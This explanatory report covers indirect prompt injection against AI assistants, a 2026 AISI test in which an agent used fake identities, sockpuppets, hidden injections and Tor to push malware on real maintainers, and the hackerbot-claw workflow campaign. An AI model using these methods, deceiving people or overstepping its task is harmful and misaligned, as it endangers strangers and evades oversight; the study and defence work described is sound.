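# AI agents that manipulate other people's AI assistants

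## How an AI assistant becomes a route to the person it serves

An AI assistant is an AI system that acts for a person or an organisation, its principal, using some of that principal's data, accounts or permissions. Examples include assistants that sort email and book travel, and coding tools that read, write and run software for a developer. An assistant reads a lot of material written by strangers and can act on what it reads, so a stranger who wants to exploit the principal can try to manipulate the assistant instead. For most of the short history of such attacks, the stranger was a human, but it can now be another AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps with software tools and little supervision. An attacking agent is one that tries to manipulate someone else's assistant, whether or not a human told it to.

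### What an assistant reads and does

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting the next token (a word or part of one). On its own, a model only produces text. Developers turn it into an assistant by connecting it to other software and running it in a loop. At each step, the model reads all the text it has been given, called its context, and writes a tool call, which is an instruction for another program to do something such as send an email or run a command. The program carries out the instruction, and the result is added to the context as text for the model to read at the next step.

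*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. At every step, an agent received the user's task, the chat history, the addresses of the open pages, a note of which tab was active, and the current state of the page. On sites like these, much of a page is text that other people typed, so the user's request and a stranger's product review reach the agent together, as one stretch of text.

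Older software had a version of this problem and mostly solved it. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type a fragment of SQL into a website form and have the database run it. Parameterised queries stopped this where developers used them, because they keep the command separate from the visitor's text, which the database never runs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no equivalent because they don't distinguish between data and instructions and only predict the next token. Developers can label a stranger's text as data, train the model to prioritise real instructions, or scan for suspicious content. These measures lower the risk, but they impose a distinction that the model itself does not make, and David C thinks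 it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely. Gavish (2026) gives a vendor's view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* and also warns that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

A small experiment shows that a document can expand the task a principal set, even when the assistant notices something odd about it. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five printed questions and asked for worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from it. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. The extra algebra was harmless, and an assistant told to answer a quiz has some reason to answer all of it,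 so the result does not show that either system would send money to a stranger.

### Indirect prompt injection

Security researchers began to speak of prompt injection in 2022. They usually assumed that the attacker was the user, who typed text into a chatbot to make it drop its developer's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which somebody other than the user supplies the text, and named them indirect prompt injection. This means placing instructions in material that an assistant will read, so that it serves the material's author instead of its principal. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two kinds of injection by the attacker, who is the end user in direct injection and the owner or supplier of the outside information in indirect injection.

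Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing Chat, the search assistant that Microsoft had recently built on GPT-4, and on small applications of their own with tools for search, email and memory. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar, where it read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on that page steered it even when the user could not see them. Bing Chat accepted text from a page that would have ended the session if the user had typed it, and in most cases the instructions affected the rest of the conversation. Injections against Copilot, GitHub's code-completion tool, worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs.

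In one test, the planted text instructed the model to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but gave no method. A researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather and mentioned in passing a job in journalism. The model then asked about topics and pen names, and once it had a name, used it to push a link. These demonstrations used 2023 models and did not measure a success rate. Greshake and colleagues concluded that an attacker may need to state only a goal and can leave the method to the assistant. They expected later models to make this easier.

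### The confused deputy

An assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's text usually breaks no rule of the computer it runs on, because it has every permission it uses. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a name that comes from a story Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988.

Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) in a system directory. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so it could save statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write there, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output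 overwrote the billing information.

Hardy could find no fault in the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until somebody granted the compiler its extra permission. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the staff and the user, and no way to specify which to use for which job. This made it a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler could then write a user's output only to a file for which the user had supplied a capability.

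An AI assistant resembles a classical confused deputy up to a point. Engineers can repair the classical kind, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because the principal's wishes and the stranger's text have gone through the same prediction process by the time it produces a tool call. The resulting advice is to assume that an attacker can do the worst that the assistant's tools allow. An attacker can't do much through an assistant that only searches the web, but through one with a mailbox, a payment card and a command line, they can do a large part of what the principal could do in person.

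### From the attacking agent to the principal

An attacking agent can begin with no access to any of the principal's accounts. It needs a channel where it can write and the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email, a calendar invitation, a comment on a software project, or a message from one agent to another. An attacker who uses a web page has to wait for the assistant to open it, but an email goes straight to its target. An assistant that processes mail automatically may read the email before the principal has asked for anything; Gavish notes that an injection may need no input from the user. The assistant takes the text into its context along with everything else, and from there the attack can reach the principal in two ways.

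One route to the principal is through the assistant's permissions. In the basic form of the confused deputy problem, the assistant makes a tool call that the principal never wanted, such as forwarding a file or running a program. The principal may find out afterwards or not at all.

The other way to reach the principal is through what the assistant tells them. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The email carried a password-protected attachment as ordinary bait for the human, and hidden text for any assistant that summarised the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the summary could still present it as legitimate or urgent. In another Barracuda example, hidden text in an invoice email told the summarising assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment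 details. The assistant didn't need to be able to make payments, because the employee who read the summary could. Greshake and colleagues had already got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly and show sources selectively, and they worried that people would trust a search engine's answer where they might have doubted a phishing email.

An attacker who tries to reach a person through their assistant may not even need to give the assistant an instruction. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes how false, slanted or incomplete information can mislead it instead. Suppose an assistant is looking for a cheap flight. If a page contains an instruction to disregard the competition, a filter may catch it. But if the page falsely advertises a 90 per cent refund after three days, there is no instruction to catch, and the assistant buys the wrong ticket while doing exactly what its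 principal asked. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases in which the model had to decide whether a document found by a search belonged in a summary for the user. Without added protection, every model passed on more than 60 per cent of the attacks.

Defences that look for hidden commands will not catch such a document, because it contains none. Developers also cannot simply make assistants harder to persuade, since an assistant that never changed course on new information would be useless for finding flights. Schlichtkrull proposes that assistants check claims and sources much as a fact-checker does, but only when the stakes justify the extra time and cost.

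Google DeepMind's list of attacks on agents, described in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, similarly separates traps that take over an agent's actions from traps that target the person the agent serves. The traps for people include misleading summaries and approval fatigue, in which someone has approved so many requests that they no longer read them.

### Where the attacking agent's aim comes from

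Sometimes a criminal directs the agent. In 2026 Proofpoint, a security company, found tools for indirect prompt injection on sale in underground forums and judged them experimental but no longer hypothetical. Cybersecurity Dive reports a price of $150 a month for prompts hidden in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invites. Such tools automate part of an attack, but not every buyer's set-up would count as an agent.

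An agent can also arrive at this attack while pursuing another task. In July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent in one of the institute's tests tried to get strangers or their coding tools to run malicious code, although nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. This was an unsanctioned action, meaning one outside what the agent's operator set or permitted. Such an attack can happen without anyone intending harm when an agent with internet access is given a hard task.

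An agent that sells for a company may also press that company's interests on a buyer's assistant. Businesses have already planted text on the web to make assistants promote them over their rivals. Researchers at Google found examples when they searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion pages a month, for known prompt-injection patterns. One of the more elaborate examples seemed to come from an automated suite for search-engine optimisation. Some sellers may be able to rely on existing dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users towards what the designer wants. In the tests of *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns steered web agents more often than they steered people.

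Manipulation is hardest to distinguish from legitimate persuasion in commerce, because a sales agent's job is to persuade. A flattering and accurate product description is advertising. Hidden instructions for the buyer's assistant to prefer one shop are manipulation on any reasonable view, and so is a false promise of a refund, but much selling falls between these cases.

The openly malicious injections Google found were mostly crude, and many looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. But detections in the malicious category rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan left out most social media and started from well-known phrasings, so it would tend to miss text written for a single target, and it would not have detected a lie that contained no instruction.

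### What changes when the attacker is an agent

Criminals weigh the cost of an attack against the likely return. Google expects that balance to move in their favour because assistants are more capable, and therefore more valuable as targets, and because attackers have begun to automate their operations with agents. Once an agent picks the targets, writes the text and reads the replies, another attempt takes little beyond computing time.

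First attempts often fail, so persistence matters. David C thinks an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and suggests that defenders watch for failed tool calls as an early sign. A person gets tired of refining an attack or finds an easier victim, but an agent can continue for as long as somebody pays for the computing or fails to notice it. The software developer Willison (2026) describes the most serious UK run, whose timeline covers 34.5 hours.

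Tailoring a message to its target also used to take a person's time, because a fraudster had to read up on each target to write something convincing. Mass phishing is generic largely for this reason. A language model can do the reading and writing for each victim separately. The model in the Bing Chat demonstration already did this to a small degree when it fitted its questions to a user who had just mentioned journalism.

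Most published research has tested something simpler than an agent with these abilities. Greshake and colleagues wrote their prompts themselves. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, a software module inserted the hostile text into the page, and Schlichtkrull prepared each document in advance. In some of the methods that Chhabra and colleagues survey, an algorithm searches for a string of characters that will make the target model comply, but it does not choose a victim, look for a channel or send a follow-up when the first message gets no answer. These tests show how an assistant responds to a given text. Far fewer researchers have measured how well it resists an agent that keeps writing new ones.

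## The July 2026 UK tests in which an agent targeted developers' coding assistants

The clearest public case of an agent targeting strangers' coding tools without being told to comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced AI models for the government. AISI was measuring how well several models could hack. An agent running on one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, spent more than a day trying to get malicious code into a real software project. It tried to persuade the project's maintainers, and it also wrote to any AI tools that might be reading on their behalf.

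### The test and the count

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. An agent works alone over many steps on a "capture the flag" challenge, in which it has to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. In this exercise, AISI compared a new range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, of which 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

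AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the model makers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Both choices were common in such tests. The agents ran inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. None tried to break out, but their internet access let them reach the outside world without doing so.

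AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long run by Mythos 5, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

### How the agent chose its target

In the long test run, the agent had to work through three connected networks and retrieve a flag from the last. AISI's instructions mistakenly put the intended way in off limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's later reconstruction of what followed. The agent first tried methods within the rules and failed. Then it noticed that a machine on the range was contacting GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. It concluded that it could put malware into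 a GitHub project and wait for the machine to download it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker compromises software that the target relies on.

The agent had no evidence of which project, if any, the machine used. It searched GitHub for words related to the range's theme and chose a small open-source project (one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). Its maintainers had no connection to AISI.

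The project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which developers use to give standing instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of the run for AISI, found that the agent often inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI agent. The more natural reading is that a human maintainer used Claude Code. The file made the project look like a better target to the agent.

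### The hidden instructions

Published summaries differ on whether the agent carried out a prompt injection or only planned one. Willison quotes a passage of AISI's technical report in which the agent "planned a prompt injection to compromise other coding agents". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Socket's *UK Cyber Test* and Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* describe an injection that the agent planted.

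The agent's own notes show that it planted the injection. When an agent's context fills up during a long task, the software around it has the model summarize its earlier work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. By then the agent had posted an issue, which is a public bug report, on the project's GitHub page and checked that anyone could see it. The issue's visible text asked the maintainer to run a script that would have fetched malware, and its hidden text addressed AI agents.

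In the notes, the issue containing the injection comes first, and the code submission is a fallback in case nobody responds. The agent therefore tried to reach the maintainer's coding tool before it began its main campaign to persuade the maintainer, although a diagram in the technical report groups the injection with later efforts to get the malicious code accepted. Nobody has reported that a coding tool acted on the hidden text.

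### The false identities and the pull request

The agent needed a GitHub account to post anything. GitHub immediately suspended its first two accounts, but a third stayed active. According to Bot Mutiny, the agent signed up through a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's checks.

It then opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer can accept or refuse. The change contained malware, but the agent described it as a fix for a crash and added that it had reviewed the code itself and thought it was ready to merge.

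The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented identities and sent five file transfers through an online service. AISI describes these as attempts to persuade people, "or their own AI coding tools", to run malicious code. An attacker using this approach does not need to know whether a person or a coding tool will open a message.

In another message, left for the next AI agent to read, the agent imitated a bot and falsely stated that the pull request had been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it. Like the false refund in Schlichtkrull's flight example, this was a lie, not a command. A coding tool with permission to merge approved changes could have acted on it without breaking any rule.

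One of AISI's agents also publicly offered to collaborate with others on the challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later AISI agents found and used these. Risky Bulletin suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those later agents. The agents were acting on text they had found on a public website, which is the weakness that an injection exploits, although no outsider's assistant was the target here.

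### The warning

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the pull request and warned the maintainer that it contained malware. AISI had not identified him, so SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* cites a Reuters report for his name.

The agent disputed the warning, writing in one reply, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It also used a second account to support the first. CybersecAsia reports that the first account was named "miraholt31" and that the second posed as a German engineer called Lena Brandt. "Brandt" claimed to have read the code and found no malware, and the first account thanked her for the independent verification. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to delay her comment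 by a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

The maintainer refused the pull request, but according to Anthropic, the agent kept pressing the maintainers until it used up its token budget, the amount of text the test allowed it to process.

AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The traffic stood out because the agents had ordinary internet access and no obvious need for Tor. Staff found the pull request, and within an hour of the alert they ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved.

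A member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for opening dangerous files. This gave the agent brief access to the sandbox, which was the attack's one small technical success. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. AISI also checked old tests for behaviour it might have missed, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it scanned around 40,000 transcripts.

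AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. The human defences in this case were good, but the agent eventually got past GitHub's account checks, and no technical control stopped it from writing to the maintainers or their assistants.

### Why the agent did it

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was trying to solve the challenge. It kept looking for ways to do so, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people.

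The instructions contributed to this. In some runs, they led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the scope of the task. The system prompt, which Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce, also told the agent not to give up if its first approach failed. The list of forbidden targets covered a few machines that supported the test and did not mention people outside it. AISI had not told the agent to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), because it was not clear that a model with alignment training needed this instruction.

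The faulty instructions explain only part of the agent's behaviour. In some other runs, the agent took unsanctioned actions even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also blames its own controls. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough, and it had no system designed to monitor evaluations as they ran.

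Willison puts more weight on the set-up. He was most surprised that AISI ran the agents without restricting their network access. Because the agents had unrestricted access and the classifiers were off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets.

He is right that the set-up made the attack possible. An agent with no internet connection cannot email a maintainer, and Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, the publicly available counterpart to Mythos 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. A model's behaviour when instructed to hack and never give up is also weak evidence of how it behaves when helping someone with a spreadsheet.

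But the other models also had internet access and no classifiers. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent, and the other five models in none. The comparison is rough because the faulty instructions affected only some runs, but it is hard to attribute the whole difference to the network settings. Willison's point is also about attacks on real targets in general, and an agent goes further when it invents a colleague or writes a hidden message for a stranger's assistant without anyone suggesting either. AISI says in its technical report, quoted by Socket, that it had never before seen unprompted deception "of this severity" aimed at a real person.

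### Replaying the attack

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. They had worked closely together and discussed their findings, so the analyses are not fully independent. Both relied on replays, in which researchers changed something in the record of the long run and let a model continue from there. Another model invented the responses of the outside world, and no replay touched the real internet.

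Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes replays of the run from different stages. From an early point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, according to figures reported by Bot Mutiny. When Anthropic added a remark to the model's earlier reasoning that its actions might harm real people, the rate fell to 13 per cent. A similar edit made almost no difference once the attack was well under way. Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2 per cent of replays from the middle or end of the attack, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation.

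Järviniemi and colleagues started from a single point, when the agent had posted its issue and was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the compaction summary, which by then contained most of the information the model had about its own past. They replaced the word "personas", which the original summary used for the maintainers, with neutral wording throughout. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as a statement that the accounts belonged to real people outside the exercise. For each number of clarifications, they ran the model 25 times, for up to 50 turns each. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

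After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. "Continued" here includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one. In a final version, the researchers added instructions not to attack and to undo what the model had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

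An explicit ban stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, whereas 16 statements of fact had not stopped it in any. But a ban that fails 12 per cent of the time is weak protection against an agent that can easily try again. The replays did not test the ban in the main instructions, where an operator would normally put such a rule and where a model might give it more weight than in a summary of its own notes.

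Anthropic found that pointing out the harm had a large effect, while AISI found no effect. Timing probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic's large effect came from replays in which the attack had not begun, whereas AISI's agent had already planted an injection. The results from Anthropic's later replays match AISI's. If timing is the explanation, an operator has a much better chance of dissuading an agent from targeting a stranger's assistant before the agent sends its first message than afterward.

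### Whether the agent took the maintainers for real people

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as simulated characters. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would look more like the result of a misunderstanding than of a willingness to harm people.

Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and found 15 types of invalid argument in its answers, which often relied on evidence that could not support the conclusion. In 90 per cent of answers, the model cited the CLAUDE.md file as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, and in 83 per cent it cited the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes what it was meant to prove. Occasionally it cited an issue or a pull request that it had created itself.

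Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would have pointed in both directions. Mythos 5 also produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered "simulated" more often, although nothing it learned justified this. The researchers had another model, Opus 5, judge the new information in 25 runs. It judged that the information counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and in favour of a link in only one.

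AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends towards whichever conclusion lets it continue its task. AISI suspects the cause is training that rewards a model for finishing tasks whether or not its reasoning is sound. It treats this as a hypothesis because it could not inspect Anthropic's training process.

The runs do not clearly show that the agent knew its targets were real and lied about it. In one replay, Mythos 5 considered adding an injection to a public GitHub thread, noticed that a real user was active there, told itself to be careful, and then decided that the scene was "presumably staged". In many other attacking runs, it did not consider harm to real people at all. The main evidence is the model's written reasoning and its answers, and neither is a reliable record of what happens inside a model. The safest conclusion is that Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer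 had little influence on how it treated them.

Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate Anthropic incident in which a monitor that read the model's reasoning would probably have missed the attack, because the reasoning made the attack sound legitimate.

### Other models

AISI also tested whether the July run was an isolated event. It built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and gave them to eight models. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

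| Model | Maker | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
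| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so a more capable model with the same disposition might go further. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate may be too low. The result for GPT-6 Astra is difficult to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs it stated, correctly, that the responses from its tools were fabricated. The rates cover supply-chain attacks of every kind, so they do not show how often a model would choose to attack through somebody's coding tool.

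Models behaved worse when they inherited an attack that was already under way. In the replays of the July run, six of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5, often continued the attack even though they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The six included GPT-5.5, which never attempted delivery in the 100 challenges. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent for the rest.

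### Why newer models did better

Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 attacked much less often in both analyses. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an unreleased research model began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about the cause, with Anthropic crediting better training and AISI suspecting that the newer models recognise when they are being tested.

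Anthropic has some evidence for its explanation. In a separate assessment of its own test incidents, it found that extra alignment training made models less likely to bend evidence in favour of their task, as measured by an evaluation not used in the training.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* leaves open what caused the newer models' improvement. Training may have helped, but these models also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, and a model that recognises such a test may behave well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it gave alignment as at least part of the purpose 45 per cent of the time. The newer Anthropic models were more likely to do so.

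AISI has the stronger case for now. Anthropic's training result concerns one habit of reasoning on one evaluation, and its replays, like AISI's, were simulations that a model might recognise as such. A better test would use a situation that looks entirely real, as the July run did by accident. But a test like that put strangers at risk in July, and according to Anthropic, AISI has committed to running these evaluations without internet access until it has stronger controls.

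An outside review may help. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident, and by the October analysis it was sharing the transcripts with METR. No METR review seems to have appeared by early December 2026. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic, but it covers the company's own incidents.

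## Attacks on coding tools through repositories, issues and pull requests

In the AISI incident, which The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) also covered, the agent could only guess whether a coding tool would read its hidden text. On many projects, a tool would have read it. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, engineers at the software company Datadog, reports more than 10,000 public GitHub workflows that run Claude Code.

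### Why coding tools are exposed

A workflow is an automated job that GitHub runs for a project when something happens, such as someone opening an issue or a pull request. Projects have long used workflows to test code and publish releases, and some now also use them to start a coding tool that sorts bug reports or reviews proposed changes. Anyone with a free account can open an issue on most public projects, so a stranger can often decide when the tool runs and write part of its context.

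The tool also holds credentials. A workflow usually has an access token, which works like a password for software and may allow changes to the project's code, and a key for the account billed for the model. On a developer's computer, a coding tool can often use whatever the developer can, including keys to cloud services. In a post reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the security engineer Aonan Guan sees a direct conflict because the tool's job requires it both to have these secrets and to read text written by strangers.

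Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md are the most direct target, because a coding tool treats them as standing instructions from the project. An outsider can propose a new version of the file in a pull request, and a carelessly configured workflow will load that version before anyone has approved it.

Issues and comments carry less authority, but the tool has to read them. GitHub's formatted view hides some text that the tool receives, so a maintainer may see a harmless request while the tool gets a longer one. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a similar weakness in Microsoft's rival service, where hidden instructions lead coding tools to use the developer's permissions to reach sensitive data.

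Error-monitoring services collect crash reports from the public's browsers and phones, so they may have to accept reports from anyone. The reports still look more trustworthy because they arrive through a service that the developer chose.

An attacker who gets a coding tool to install a malicious dependency, a package of other people's code that a project needs, may not have to manipulate the model any further, because installing a package can run its code immediately. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, showed that a repository with no obviously malicious code could still lead Claude Code to run harmful commands. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection*, classes this as an incident that caused direct harm, but it describes a demonstration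 and names no victim. Plugins carry a similar risk. Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding tools checked their plugins.

### hackerbot-claw

A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, created on 20 February 2026, attacked the workflows of at least seven open-source projects over the next ten days. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reconstructed the campaign from public logs for StepSecurity, which sells workflow protection.

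Most of the attacks targeted badly configured workflows rather than a model. The account sent pull requests with commands in a script, a file name or the name of a branch (a separate line of work in a project), and the workflows ran them.

| Project | Where the attack was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Script | Code ran and sent out an access token that could change the project |
| Akri | Script | Code ran |
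| Trivy | Build file | Code ran, and a stolen token led to a takeover of the project |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | File name | Code ran, and the attacker added a harmless commit |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | Branch name | Code probably ran: a step that should take milliseconds took over two and a half minutes |
| RustPython | Branch name | A command started, but an encoding error stopped the main payload |
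| Ambient Code's platform | Instruction file | The coding tool refused |

Sharma puts the number of compromised projects at four, five and six in different parts of the same post, and InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives five. The evidence can support any of these numbers. The attacker's code certainly ran at four projects, if one accepts Datadog's own confirmation of a case that Sharma rated only as likely. Counting Microsoft's probable case makes five, and counting RustPython, where a command started but failed, makes six. InfoQ leniently includes RustPython in its five.

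Sources also differ on the number of targets. Hamsen and colleagues found 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories in the account's activity log for 27 February to 2 March. The nine include Datadog's main agent project, which is not on Sharma's list of seven.

The attacker did the most damage to Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security. Nineteen minutes after the malicious workflow run, the attacker used the stolen token to post a jokey note on the project's front page, claiming that the token had been revoked and the project was safe. According to Aqua's disclosure, the attacker also used the token to make the repository private, replace it with an empty one, delete years of releases (178, according to InfoQ) and publish a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions. Aqua removed the vulnerable workflow and the suspicious file,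 and brought the project back online.

The attack did little damage at Datadog. The company's model-based system for screening pull requests raised an alert within seconds of the first one, and the command in it failed. Eighteen minutes later the attacker opened a second pull request, and its command ran within 15 seconds, too fast for a person to step in. The attacker could add a new branch to the project, but company-wide rules protected the main code and the releases, and the workflow held no critical secrets. Datadog merged a fix about eleven hours after the first attempt.

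### What the account said of itself

In its profile, the account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. In a file it published, it claimed to work from an index of 47 kinds of vulnerability and to scan projects, verify flaws and exploit them by itself.

The logs record what the account did and when, and some of its activity looks automated. It made six attempts on awesome-go in 18 hours, revising its method until the fifth and sixth worked. But a person with a coding tool and some scripts could have produced the same logs, and they don't establish which model was involved or who picked the targets. Sharma accepts the account's description of itself as an AI agent. Hamsen and colleagues also call the attacker an AI agent, although one of their picture captions says only that it claimed to be one.

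"Research" is the least credible part of the description. A researcher might leave a harmless commit to prove a point, as the account did at Datadog, but wouldn't need to delete a project's releases.

### The reviewers that refused

At Ambient Code, a workflow had Claude Code review each pull request and told it to read CLAUDE.md first. The workflow used the pull request's version of that file, even when an outsider had submitted it. In its pull request, hackerbot-claw replaced the file's 109 lines with friendly instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

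Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, refused and put a warning to the maintainers at the top of its review. The account then tried a subtler version that presented the instructions as the project's review guidelines. Claude identified the file it had loaded as the attacker's, refused again, and recommended that the maintainers close both pull requests. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

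The same workflow had a setting that limited the tool to a few commands for reading and commenting. Sharma gives this setting too little credit in calling Claude's detection the only defence that held in the whole campaign. If the injection had worked, the limit would have prevented the change to the front page. The tool could still have posted the false approval as a comment, and a maintainer in a hurry might have believed it.

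Less than two hours after its code ran in the scanner project, hackerbot-claw also targeted a Claude-based tool that sorts new issues in Datadog's main agent project. It opened two issues containing instructions to relabel every open issue and to change the file that sets who reviews code. The text mentioned specific defensive instructions from the tool's prompt, so whoever wrote it had studied the workflow. Claude ignored both injections and sorted the issues as usual. The attacker would have gained little from success, because the account it tried to add as a reviewer was invalid and the tool had no access to sensitive secrets.

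InfoQ calls the attempt on Ambient Code the first documented attack by one AI on another, which is right only if the hackerbot-claw account was run by an AI, as it claimed. All four of its attempts were refused, but that is a small sample, with only two attempts at each project. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker had a 21.7 per cent chance of success over 100 attempts against Opus 4.6, a model of the same generation.

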